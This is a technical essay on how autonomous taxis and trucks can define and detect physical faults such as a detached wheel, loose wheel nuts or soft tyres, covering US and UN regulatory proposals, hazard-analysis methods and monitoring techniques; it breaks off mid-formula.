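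According to the paper, analysts may not be able to count on a pilot to handle a failure if the pilot has too little time to respond, cannot keep track of the situation well enough, or has lost the necessary skill through lack of practice. Even an alert and skilled pilot may sometimes be unable to help. For example, if the control system that adjusts the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear how the pilot could recover.

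Even so, Neogi and colleagues expect these aircraft to rely on people to handle surprises for the foreseeable future. They cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. About a quarter of all the incidents therefore involved a malfunction without written instructions. The analysis covers only successful interventions, so it doesn't measure how often pilots fail. But the figures suggest that a system limited to existing procedures would lack much of what pilots contribute.

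Assigning someone to watch for a fault does not ensure that they will find it. In one project described in the paper, a team at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of drone deliveries with five electric vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight. The researchers varied how the operation shared information and when monitoring took place, but no arrangement detected the problem perfectly. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload. According to the paper, people may postpone or skip it when they are busy, and usually nobody notices the omission while everything is going well.

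### Warning lights without a driver

Dashboard warning lights rely on a driver to notice them. When a sensor detects low brake fluid, for instance, the car may only turn on a lamp and leave the driver to decide whether to stop. In a driverless taxi, there may be nobody watching the lamp, so the ADS needs to receive the same signal electronically and have a rule for responding to it.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 135, which covers the brakes of cars and other light vehicles, requires a brake warning light visible to the driver. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes for vehicles that have an automated driving system (ADS) and no manual controls. These vehicles would no longer need a brake pedal, but their warning light would have to be visible from every seat. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*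 (2026), the agency tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. The parking-brake light would no longer be necessary, because the ADS monitors the parking brake. NHTSA is also asking whether app notifications or other alerts inside the vehicle would work better than a lamp, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

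A warning light that everyone can see could persuade a passenger not to start a journey, but it is much less useful at 100 km/h, when the passenger has no brake. NHTSA expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to tell the vehicle to stop, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. But Sidley quotes a footnote in which the agency says it "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers should do this or how the ADS should respond. None of the changes that Sidley and Mondaq describe require the ADS to respond when the warning light comes on. NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal does not address whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given situation. The agency would deal with passenger stop requests through its powers over safety defects for now, and later through performance standards for the ADS.

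The tests in FMVSS 135 also assume a driver. They limit the tester's force on the brake pedal to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. For a vehicle without a pedal, the proposal would replace this limit with the manufacturer's specification for the braking command. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

State officials have asked NHTSA to wait. In a letter of 26 August, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators argues that passengers and emergency workers need manual brakes, particularly when a vehicle is not working, and that the agency should first settle how a passenger's request to stop would interact with the automated brakes (AAMVA (2026)). NHTSA replies to the first point that passengers could misuse a manual control, deliberately or by accident. A brake pedal would let a passenger who smells burning stop the car, but it would also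 let a frightened passenger stop it in a motorway lane.

Other proposals treat driver displays as unnecessary. Earlier in 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the gear-position display in vehicles without manual controls, which is sensible because the display exists to help a person drive. A lighting proposal followed on 23 October. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that it would remove some warning-light requirements that the agency considers unnecessary. FMVSS 101, which covers illuminated indicators more generally, was still only a candidate for revision when Sidley reviewed the programme in June. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without manual controls, received an exemption from parts of eight standards on 30 July, including the one for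 brakes, without waiting for these rule changes.

Congress could also settle some of these questions with one law. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would prevent safety standards from requiring "equipment intended only to support a human driver" in a vehicle that only an ADS can drive, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The gear display clearly fits that description. A brake warning light is harder to classify, because it was originally meant to inform a driver and NHTSA now wants it to inform passengers.

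### What truck drivers must check

US regulations require commercial truck drivers to look for some problems themselves. Before setting off, drivers must be satisfied that the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, coupling devices and other listed parts are in good working order. They must also review the last inspection report if it recorded defects. On the road, they generally have to check the cargo within the first 50 miles and again at intervals. At the end of the day, they must report any defects they have found.

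Another regulation allows a truck found to be unsafe during a trip to continue only to the nearest place where it can be safely repaired, and only if this is less dangerous than leaving it on the road. The regulation does not specify how anyone is to discover the problem. In a conventional truck, the driver can feel a vibration or see smoke in the mirror.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, requested public comment on automated trucks in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023). According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the agency holds that companies running level 4 or 5 trucks must follow the existing inspection rules unless it changes them. But these trucks could run almost continuously, stopping only for fuel and maintenance, so FMCSA asked whether long periods without direct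 human observation call for extra inspections. Roadside inspections are also a problem, because officers normally ask the driver to help test the brakes, the lights and the coupling between tractor and trailer.

### The enhanced truck inspection

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), whose standards roadside inspectors use across North America, has developed an enhanced inspection programme to replace the driver's check. Its board approved the programme in 2022, and the first inspectors trained for certification in February 2023. CVSA (2025) counted 68 certified inspectors by June 2025.

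The inspectors work for the trucking industry and must pass an exam. Before dispatch, an inspector physically examines the tractor and trailer, and neither may leave with a defect. The inspector uploads the results to a CVSA database before the truck enters a public road. The truck must be inspected again within 24 hours, for example at a freight or refuelling stop, which starts a new 24-hour period. The standard for these later inspections is a little looser. According to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which has studied the programme with CVSA, a truck may continue to its destination with minor defects that are not critical to safety.

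In return, the truck can normally drive past roadside inspection stations, but it loses this privilege if its inspection has expired. It has to transmit its status, and the station's system then retrieves the stored inspection. If the ADS is switched off or the truck sends no signal, officers treat it as an ordinary truck with a human driver. Otherwise they stop it only for an imminent hazard, a traffic violation or a problem with its size or weight.

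For faults that exist before departure, this inspection is probably better than a driver's walk around the truck. A trained inspector who measures the brakes should find thin pads or a small leak more reliably than a driver in a hurry to leave. However, CVSA's presentation describes the procedure but does not compare the defects that the two methods find. The programme was still voluntary when the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute described it.

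The inspection cannot detect a fault that begins after the inspector leaves. On the road, a bearing may lose its grease, a tyre may pick up a bolt, wheel nuts may work loose, or debris may cut an air line. A driverless truck averaging 90 km/h for 22 of the 24 hours between inspections would cover almost 2,000 km. A solo human driver in the US may generally drive no more than 11 hours before a long rest, so a conventional truck would typically cover about half that distance before its next pre-trip check.

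Drivers' own walk-round checks have the same limitation, but the driver then stays with the truck. The enhanced inspection replaces the walk-round but not the driver's presence during the trip. The provision for imminent hazards depends on somebody noticing one, and unless the ADS has monitors that can detect the smoking bearing, that person may be another motorist who calls the police or an officer who sees the smoke as the truck passes.

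Inspecting trucks more often would shorten the time between inspections, but a bearing can go from warm to dangerous within a single leg of a journey. No practical schedule could ensure that an inspector is beside the truck when that happens.

### Federal proposals for driverless trucks

FMCSA is preparing a rule on driverless trucks that could change the requirements for inspection, repair and maintenance. It planned to publish the proposal in August 2026, but had not done so when the Department of Transportation released its national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the strategy gives neither a new date nor details of the proposal.

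FMCSA has moved faster on a driver duty that equipment can more easily perform. When a truck stops on the shoulder, its driver normally has to set out warning triangles. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that the agency now allows driverless trucks to use cab-mounted beacons instead. A beacon can replace the triangles because they have one known purpose. A driver's attention to the truck is harder to replace because its purpose has not been specified in the same way.

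A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would go further and give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, manufacturers would have to submit a safety case that includes a hazard analysis and shows that the truck is at least as safe as one driven by a human. They would also take on a human driver's duties for the real-time driving task. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

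Much will depend on what "driving task" means in the eventual standard. Checking the tyres before departure is inspection and steering is driving, but noticing mid-trip that a wheel has begun to wobble could be either. The national strategy leaves NHTSA in charge of automated driving systems and FMCSA in charge of how trucking companies inspect and maintain their vehicles, so each agency could reasonably expect the other's rules to cover the wobble.

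## Turning an obvious fault into a written definition

Engineers have to tell an autonomous vehicle how to recognise a fault such as a wheel that wobbles mid-trip. They do this by writing a fault definition, a testable condition that specifies the signals, thresholds and timing for declaring a fault. A person can understand "a wheel has come off", but a computer cannot test it, because ordinary cars have no sensor that reports whether a wheel is attached.

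Suppose a driverless taxi loses its left front wheel at 100 km/h. The numbers here are illustrative, and a manufacturer would need to replace them with measurements from its own vehicle.

### What the taxi can measure

When the wheel comes off, that corner of the taxi usually drops until the brake disc or a suspension arm scrapes along the road. The taxi leans to the left, and the drag pulls it that way. That corner also contributes almost nothing to steering or braking. Anyone on board would hear and feel all of this.

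None of the taxi's sensors gives a simple indication of the fault. The taxi has a speed sensor at each wheel, a gyroscope that measures how fast it is turning, accelerometers, and a steering-angle sensor. It may also have sensors for tyre pressure and suspension height.

The wheel-speed sensor can mislead because it usually measures the rotation of the hub, which the wheel bolts onto, and the hub often stays on the car when the wheel comes off. If the motor drives that hub, it may spin faster than before because the road no longer resists it. An undriven hub may coast for a while or jam against the road. The tyre-pressure sensor comes off with the wheel and may keep transmitting a normal pressure until it is out of range. The software may then take several minutes to report the missing signal, since these sensors transmit only occasionally to save their batteries. Suspension height isn't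 conclusive either, because a front-heavy car that loses a rear wheel can balance on the other three, with the empty corner clear of the road.

### From a first draft to a usable definition

| Draft condition | Lost wheels it would miss | What else would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| A hub reads zero while the taxi is moving | Any whose hub keeps turning | A wheel that locks under braking, or a broken sensor wire |
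| A hub's speed differs by 20% from that of the opposite hub | One whose hub is coasting at its old speed | A tight turn, or a wheel spinning on ice |
| The same 20% difference, ignored while anti-lock braking or traction control is active | Most of them | A tight turn |
| Any two of: a hub speed 15% away from its expected value, an unexplained lean towards that corner, an unexplained pull towards it | One that was already missing when the taxi set off | A burst tyre, or a strong crosswind on a tall vehicle |

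Tight turns cause false alarms because the outer wheel has further to travel. If the middle of an axle follows a circle of radius R, and its wheels are a distance w apart, the ratio of their speeds is

outer speed / inner speed = (R + w/2) / (R − w/2)

With a turning radius R of 6 metres and a track width w of 1.6 metres, the outer wheel turns about 31% faster than the inner one, so an undamaged taxi making a U-turn would report a missing wheel. The engineer can avoid this by calculating an expected speed for each hub from the taxi's speed, steering angle and rate of turn.

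Ice is harder to deal with because a wheel slipping on it can turn much slower or faster than the road speed, as a bare hub tends to do. Anti-lock braking and traction control activate in response to this mismatch, so suspending the check whenever they are active would switch it off just when the taxi needed it. A better approach is to reduce the braking and motor torque at that corner briefly. A tyre that is touching the road will usually return to road speed, whereas a bare hub has nothing to turn it.

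The definition also needs a persistence time, which is how long the condition must last before the system declares a fault. A short delay filters out potholes, but the taxi may not have long. If it is 1.9 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. With a sideways acceleration a of 1.5 m/s² and no correction, it covers that distance d in

t = √(2d / a) = √(2 × 0.8 / 1.5) ≈ 1.0 second

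ISO 26262 calls the time between a fault and a possible hazard the fault-tolerant time interval. A persistence time of 0.3 seconds leaves about 0.7 seconds for the computer and the brakes to respond. Waiting two seconds would prevent more false alarms, but by then the taxi could be in the next lane. A lane-keeping controller would probably delay the hazard by steering against the pull, but this would also make the pull harder to detect. The definition should therefore cover both whether the taxi stays straight and how much steering that takes.

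| Part of the definition | Entry for the left front wheel |
|---|---|
| Physical effects | Corner drops, drags and loses grip |
| Signals | Hub speeds, steering angle, rate of turn, acceleration, suspension height if fitted |
| Threshold | Any two of: hub speed 15% from expected, 2° of unexplained lean, unexplained pull |
| Persistence time | 0.3 seconds, or 0.6 seconds if anti-lock braking or traction control is active |
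| Operating conditions | Above 10 km/h, with a separate check before departure |
| Severity | Life-threatening |
| Time before harm | About 1 second at 100 km/h |
| Required response | Stop accelerating, slow without hard braking, stop, and stay stopped until someone inspects the wheel |

The last entry matters because some of the evidence disappears when the taxi stops. Every hub then reads zero and nothing pulls to the left. If the software cleared the fault as soon as the condition stopped being true, the taxi could stop and then set off again with the same fault. The minimum speed also means the definition can't detect a wheel stolen overnight while the taxi is parked, so a check before departure has to cover that case.

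The definition requires the taxi to stop but does not specify where. With a front wheel missing, the taxi may be unable to steer to the shoulder. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) recognises that stopping in the vehicle's path is sometimes the best or only response to a system failure.

### Finding the faults to define

Everyone can already name a detached wheel. To find less familiar faults, engineers use FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, which start from different places.

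FMEA starts from components. A wheel nut, for example, can lose its clamping force if a mechanic tightened it badly. The wheel then shifts on the hub, the studs bend and crack, the other nuts take more load, and the wheel eventually comes off. The wheel is loose before it comes off, and a loose wheel is worth defining as a separate fault. It can shake the car once per revolution, at a frequency of v / (2πr), where v is the car's speed and r is the tyre's radius. At 100 km/h with a radius of 0.33 metres, that is about 13 times a second. Snow packed into the wheel can cause the same vibration, so the definition would need another criterion, such as whether the shaking gets worse.

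The FMEA handbook that American and German car industry bodies published in 2019 includes a supplement on monitoring. It rates how well the driver or the system would detect a fault while the car is in use, so it can show where an analysis relies on the driver. But FMEA usually covers one component at a time, and it has no entry for a branch wedged under the floor, because the branch is not a component.

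HAZOP starts from deviations from intended function. Each wheel should carry part of the car's weight and transmit steering, braking and driving forces to the road. Applying the prompt "no" to this function gives a corner of the car that transmits no force, which could mean a detached wheel, a broken ball joint or a deep hole in the road. "Less" suggests a flat tyre or ice, and "as well as" might suggest a rope wound around the axle. The team has to think of examining this function, but it doesn't need to know which bolt broke.

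STPA starts from control actions and defines four ways they can be unsafe. An obvious unsafe action here is that the ADS keeps commanding 100 km/h after the wheel has come off. Analysts then ask how this could happen even if the computer works as designed. The software might, for example, attribute an implausible hub speed to a broken sensor and ignore it. This leads to a requirement that the ADS treat such a reading as a possible lost wheel until other signals rule that out. An analysis of wheel nuts would probably not produce that requirement. STPA does not supply the 15% threshold or the 0.3 seconds, which have to come from vehicle tests.

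Using all three methods makes sense. For the wheel, FMEA identifies the early warning, HAZOP groups different causes that have the same effect, and STPA identifies a way that working software could discard the evidence.

### Koopman and Fratrik's list

Engineers can also start from an existing list. Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) lists system limitations, faults and fault responses that autonomous vehicle developers need to consider. The vehicle faults include burst tyres, brake and steering failures, uncommanded engine power, bald tyres and misaligned wheels. The list also covers errors in perception, planning, maps and training data.

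Some entries would be easy to overlook, such as an empty sensor-cleaning fluid tank or a bent bracket that points a sensor the wrong way. Others cover what happens after a fault, including how the system resumes using a repaired component. In the taxi example, somebody has to decide who may clear the fault after a mechanic refits the wheel, and what the software must check before the taxi carries passengers.

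The list does not mention a detached wheel. The closest entry is equipment damage, which includes "catastrophic loss" from events such as collisions, lightning strikes and leaving the road. The list is more useful as a set of categories than as an inventory, because a developer who checked only the named examples could miss the detached wheel, but would probably think of it after asking what else counts as equipment damage.

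Koopman and Fratrik also combine each fault with the operating conditions, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, and the manoeuvre it is performing. Thirty faults, ten sets of conditions, twenty kinds of event and ten manoeuvres give 60,000 combinations. Many would need the same response, but losing a wheel on a straight, empty road is a different problem from losing one halfway through a turn across traffic.

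### Standards for roads, metros and mines

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and gives developers lists of prompts. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that the prompts encourage developers to think about exceptional aspects of a vehicle's operating conditions. (Koopman also helped write UL 4600.) A prompt about equipment damage would lead a developer to consider wheels, but the developer would still have to choose the signals and thresholds.

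IEC 62267, the international standard for driverless urban railways, takes more account of the jobs that staff used to do. On a train with no staff aboard, it assigns the detection of fire, smoke and derailment to technical systems, control-centre staff, or both. The term "derailment" describes an effect, whether the cause is a broken wheel, a broken rail or an object on the track, and some driverless trains carry a detector that works whatever the cause.

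ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It combines risk assessment with requirements for functions such as braking, steering, positioning and communication. A mine can control who enters the area where the machines work, so a haul truck that loses a wheel can often stop where it is. A taxi that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

Metros and mines operate in controlled environments, which makes outside hazards easier to list. This helps less with mechanical faults, since a wheel nut can work loose on a fenced site as easily as on a public road. Fencing mainly changes the number of people nearby and the choice of response.

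### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must show that automated driving performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A competent driver would certainly notice a missing wheel, but this standard does not give engineers a threshold for detecting one.

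Japan's representative explained to the forum in March that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules). A June amendment to a parallel regulation also has manufacturers describe how the ADS responds to failures, for example by using backup systems or removing automated functions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

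The most relevant requirement, paragraph 6.1.4.2, concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Under guidance proposed through UNECE, these words have no distinct meanings and cover any failure in the ADS's ability to perform the driving task under its intended conditions. They include faults within the ADS, warning signals from other systems, and faults with no warning signal that a driver would perceive.

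That last group nearly matches the definition of a gross physical fault. If authorities accept the proposed reading, a manufacturer could not excuse a failure to detect a lost wheel by pointing out that no warning light had come on. But the manufacturer would still have to translate what a driver perceives into signals and times.

Paragraph 6.1.3.3.2 addresses whether a vehicle may move again after a collision. According to another UNECE proposal, the paragraph makes an exception where the vehicle needs to move before anyone can verify the operational state of the ADS. This implies that verification normally comes first. The proposal also says that a road safety agent, such as a police officer, may be allowed to drive the vehicle manually. Confirming that the ADS works is useful, but the vehicle could still have a ruptured fuel line or an injured person beneath it.

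The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, but not how it must do so or what state it must end in. Under draft UNECE guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition when one is necessary. According to the reasoning behind an SAE proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they need not report that the vehicle reached it in an unsafe place. A taxi that lost a wheel and stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as having reached the condition successfully.

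Some of this may change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an autumn paper in which the UK identifies requirements without specific assessment provisions, and another on open questions about mitigated risk conditions, including those that follow faults and collisions. The guidance document is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

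The regulation, which will be number 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement, meaning at least 13, object. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement and voted for identical rules under a 1998 agreement, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Individual countries still issue the approvals, so entry into force will not by itself put driverless cars on the road, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes.

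### What California manufacturers must report

California already collects reports of individual failures. Under the December 2025 version of its regulations, manufacturers must report failures that prevent the automation from reliably performing its share of the driving task. The California DMV template requires the date, time, location, vehicle identification number and causes, along with a description of what happened that a non-technical person can understand. The description matters because "hardware issue" could mean a detached wheel or a failed camera.

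The template covers permits for testing with a driver and for deployment at level 3. A driverless level 4 taxi has neither permit, so a wheel it lost would not appear on this form, although it might appear in a collision report. For privately owned vehicles, manufacturers must report each failure but can leave out the date, time, location and identification number. Without those details, it would be hard to discover that several vehicles had lost wheels after work at the same garage.

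### Can the list ever be long enough?

One view is that engineers can make a vehicle safe if they keep adding faults to the list. Each incident produces a new definition, every vehicle in the fleet receives it, and unexpected faults become rarer. This is an advantage over human drivers, who mostly have to learn from their own experience.

Koopman and Widen object that autonomous vehicles operate in an open world, where developers cannot anticipate everything. They criticise ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, for assuming that developers can identify and deal with enough scenarios before deployment. Doing so may be impossible if hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning much of the risk comes from a very large number of events that are each rare.

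How much a list of observed faults reduces surprises depends on how many kinds of fault there are and how often each occurs. Suppose two fleets each experience one fault per 100,000 km. The first has ten kinds of fault, each occurring once per million km. After 10 million km of testing, engineers will have seen about 100 faults and almost certainly all ten kinds. The second has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion km. After the same distance, engineers will also have seen about 100 faults, but nearly all will be of different kinds, and about 9,900 kinds will remain unseen. Adding every observed fault to the list would reduce the second fleet's rate of surprises by only about 1%.

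Nobody knows exactly where gross physical faults fall between these extremes. They are probably easier to list than everything a car might meet on the road, because a car has a finite number of parts. But parts can break in combination, and outside objects can get lodged in them, so listing every part would not cover every fault.

The best reply to the objection is that engineers can define broad effects without listing their causes. A car can move in only a few ways. If it turns, leans or slows differently than expected from its commands and the road, something needs attention, even if nobody has thought of the cause. The two-out-of-three definition for the taxi already works like this to some extent, since it would also detect many broken ball joints and burst tyres. This reply is consistent with the position of Koopman and Widen, who accept that there may be technical ways to achieve acceptable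 safety despite heavy-tailed hazards.

Defining a fault by its effect on the car's motion works well when that effect appears quickly. It doesn't work for leaking fuel, or for a smoking bearing while the wheel still turns freely. It can also lead to detection that is too late, since a loose wheel may have little effect on the car's path until it comes off. The same effect can also call for different responses, because an object dragging under the car could be a branch or a person.

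Developers therefore need specific definitions for faults that they can catch early or that require a special response, and broad ones for the rest. They also need a way to discover faults that both kinds of definition miss. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 requires field feedback and safety performance indicators, which measure how safely a system is operating. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested indicators based on following distance and time to collision, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, but a taxi with loose wheel nuts can still keep a safe distance from the car in front. A better indicator for this fault would be the number of loose wheels that mechanics find after the taxi's own monitors have missed them.

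## How monitors detect a defined fault

A monitor tests live signals against the taxi's fault definition many times a second. The simplest monitors check whether a reading is possible, while the most complex combine the results of many tests to identify which component has failed.

### Detecting, locating and identifying a fault

Engineers usually divide the work into detection, isolation and identification. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation locates the faulty component, and identification determines the fault's type and size. The monitor detects a fault when it registers the taxi pulling to the left for no apparent reason. It uses an odd hub speed to isolate the fault to the left front corner, and it identifies the fault if it can also distinguish a missing wheel from a burst tyre.

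The taxi can start slowing down as soon as it detects the pull, because slowing down is appropriate for both a missing wheel and a burst tyre. It needs fault isolation to tell a lost wheel from a broken wheel-speed sensor, and fault identification would help the mechanic.

Most engineers call finding the faulty component "isolation", but Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) call it "identification" in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. They say it is useful because some faults are more severe than others, designers can use fault statistics to decide what to improve, and regulators can trace responsibility after an accident.

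### Limits and heartbeats

A range limit rejects values that a quantity could never have, such as a road speed of 900 km/h. A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast. Tyres on a dry road can slow a car by roughly 10 metres per second every second, so readings taken 0.1 seconds apart should not differ by more than about 1 m/s, or 3.6 km/h. A larger drop suggests a broken sensor, but a collision would also cause one, and a monitor that discarded the reading would lose evidence of the crash.

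A sensor that freezes and keeps repeating a reasonable value passes both checks, so some monitors also flag a value that stays exactly the same for too long.

The usual basic check for software is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the use of heartbeats on a driverless racing car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, where cars reach about 280 km/h. Separate programs control the car's steering, speed and other functions. A monitor records when each critical program last sent a heartbeat and responds if the gap grows too long. If the heartbeats carry consecutive numbers, the monitor can also count how many went missing.

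How long a monitor waits for a missing signal depends on what the signal is for. HALO stops the car after 500 milliseconds without a satellite position. At 40 metres per second the car covers 20 metres in that time, the furthest the team felt safe driving on an estimated position. HALO waits 10 seconds for the signal from the pits and 25 seconds for the race officials' signal, because radio reception is poor on parts of the track. It also stops the car if the satellite receiver reports a standard deviation in position above 35 centimetres, since a larger error could put the car into a wall.

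Heartbeats and timeouts work well for detecting that a collision has torn off a sensor, because the sensor stops sending messages. They are much less useful for checking a program that is still running, which could send every heartbeat on time while calculating the wrong steering angle. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) presents monitors for automated shuttle buses that also measure how often messages arrive and how late they are. These measurements tend to change when something goes wrong, even if the program has not stopped.

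### Comparing one sensor with another

If two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree by more than their normal errors, at least one of them is wrong. This comparison detects the fault but cannot identify which sensor is faulty. With three sensors, a monitor can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, unless the same fault has affected both of those.

Harder and colleagues could not use voting because their car had too few sensors and the competition rules prohibited hardware changes. HALO instead chooses between position sources using each source's own accuracy estimate. It normally uses a filter that combines satellite positions, motion sensors and wheel speeds to produce 100 positions a second. If the filter's variance exceeds 0.1225 square metres (a standard deviation of 35 centimetres), HALO switches to the more accurate of two satellite receivers, which produce only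 20 positions a second.

In one recorded run, the filter's variance rose to 0.12385 (a standard deviation of about 35 centimetres), while the satellite variance was 0.000069 (less than one centimetre). HALO switched to the satellite positions, and the car drove slightly more slowly because positions now arrived a fifth as often. HALO can return to the filter only after several good estimates in a row, which stops it from switching rapidly back and forth.

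This method fails if a source is wrong but reports that it is accurate. Comparing the positions themselves would catch some of those cases.

Combining sensors can also hide a fault. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that methods that fuse camera, lidar and radar data can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car with a broken radar could therefore drive normally for weeks, until fog blocked its cameras' view and it could no longer compensate for the radar.

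### Finding a soft tyre from wheel speeds

A physical relationship can sometimes replace a missing sensor. *Virtual Sensors of Tire Pressure and Road Friction* (Gustafsson, Drevo and colleagues, 2001) described how to infer tyre pressure and wheel imbalance from signals that a car already produces. A soft tyre is usually too subtle to count as a gross physical fault, but detecting one shows how a monitor can separate a fault from normal driving.

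A wheel turns at a rate of

ω = v / r

where v is the speed at which it travels along the road and r is its rolling radius. A tyre that loses air has a slightly smaller radius and must turn faster to keep up. If r shrinks by 1%, ω rises by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1%.

Bends have a larger effect, as they did in the taxi's U-turn. For a car with a track width of 1.6 metres, even a gentle bend with a radius of 100 metres makes the outer wheels turn 1.6% faster than the inner ones, which is more than the 1% difference caused by the soft tyre. A monitor that only compared left and right wheel speeds would either raise an alarm on every such bend or need a threshold too high to detect the soft tyre.

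Comparing diagonal pairs solves this problem:

D = (left front + right rear) / (right front + left rear) − 1

Each pair has one wheel on the inside of the bend and one on the outside, so the bend slows one and speeds up the other by the same amount. In the table, 100 is the speed of a wheel with a properly inflated tyre on a straight road, and each soft tyre has lost 1% of its radius.

| Situation | Left front | Right front | Left rear | Right rear | D |
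|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend, sound tyres | 99.2 | 100.8 | 99.2 | 100.8 | 0 |
| Straight road, left front soft | 101 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +0.5% |
| Left bend, left front soft | 100.2 | 100.8 | 99.2 | 100.8 | +0.5% |
| Straight road, both front tyres soft | 101 | 101 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Straight road, all four soft | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 0 |

The diagonal comparison misses two soft tyres on the same axle or the same side. The monitor can find these by also comparing front with rear and left with right, using a gyroscope to correct the left-right comparison for bends in the road. But comparing wheels cannot reveal four equally soft tyres, which are likely on a car that nobody has checked for months.

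Systems that compare wheel speeds cannot detect an equal pressure loss in all four tyres, so one option that the US regulator NHTSA considered required a warning only when one to three tyres lost pressure. NHTSA's 2005 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tire Pressure Monitoring Systems; Controls and Displays*, instead requires new light vehicles to detect when one or more tyres, up to all four, are at least 25% below the recommended pressure. *An Evaluation of Existing Tire Pressure Monitoring Systems* (Grygier, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) found that, among the systems then available, pressure sensors detected soft tyres better and warned faster than systems based on wheel speed.

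Wheel-speed signals contain another clue that does not depend on the other wheels. *Technical Review* (2019) covers methods that treat the tyre as a spring that twists as it rolls. Its natural frequency of vibration is

f = (1/2π) √(k/J)

where k is its stiffness in twisting and J is its moment of inertia. If a loss of pressure reduces k by 10%, the frequency falls by about 5%, even if the other three tyres have changed in the same way. According to Technion's *Wheel Pressure Estimate*, combining this method with the comparison of radii makes it possible to find a pressure loss in each tyre separately.

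Identification is still uncertain because a 1% reduction in a 33-centimetre radius is about 3 millimetres, and a worn tyre can easily be that much smaller than a new one. Someone therefore has to recalibrate a wheel-speed system after a tyre change. If they do this while one tyre is soft, the system will store the fault as normal.

### Testing a prediction error

A broken tie rod has no sensor of its own, but a monitor can look for its effect on how the car turns. It calculates a residual, the difference between the measured rate of turn and the rate that a model predicts. If the tyres do not slip, the predicted rate is approximately

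rate of turn = vδ / L

where v is the car's speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. At 10 m/s, with a wheel angle of 2 degrees and 2.8 metres between the axles, the car should turn at about 7.1 degrees per second. Suppose the gyroscope measures only 4.1. The residual is −3.0 degrees per second. The steering-angle sensor usually sits on the steering column, upstream of the tie rod, so it would go on reporting the intended angle after the rod had broken.

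Whether three degrees per second is alarming depends on how accurate the prediction normally is. A Kalman filter keeps track of this. It predicts the next readings from a model of the vehicle, calculates how uncertain the predictions and sensors are, and then uses the actual readings to correct its estimate. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, describe the traditional chi-square test on the filter's prediction errors:

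χ² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

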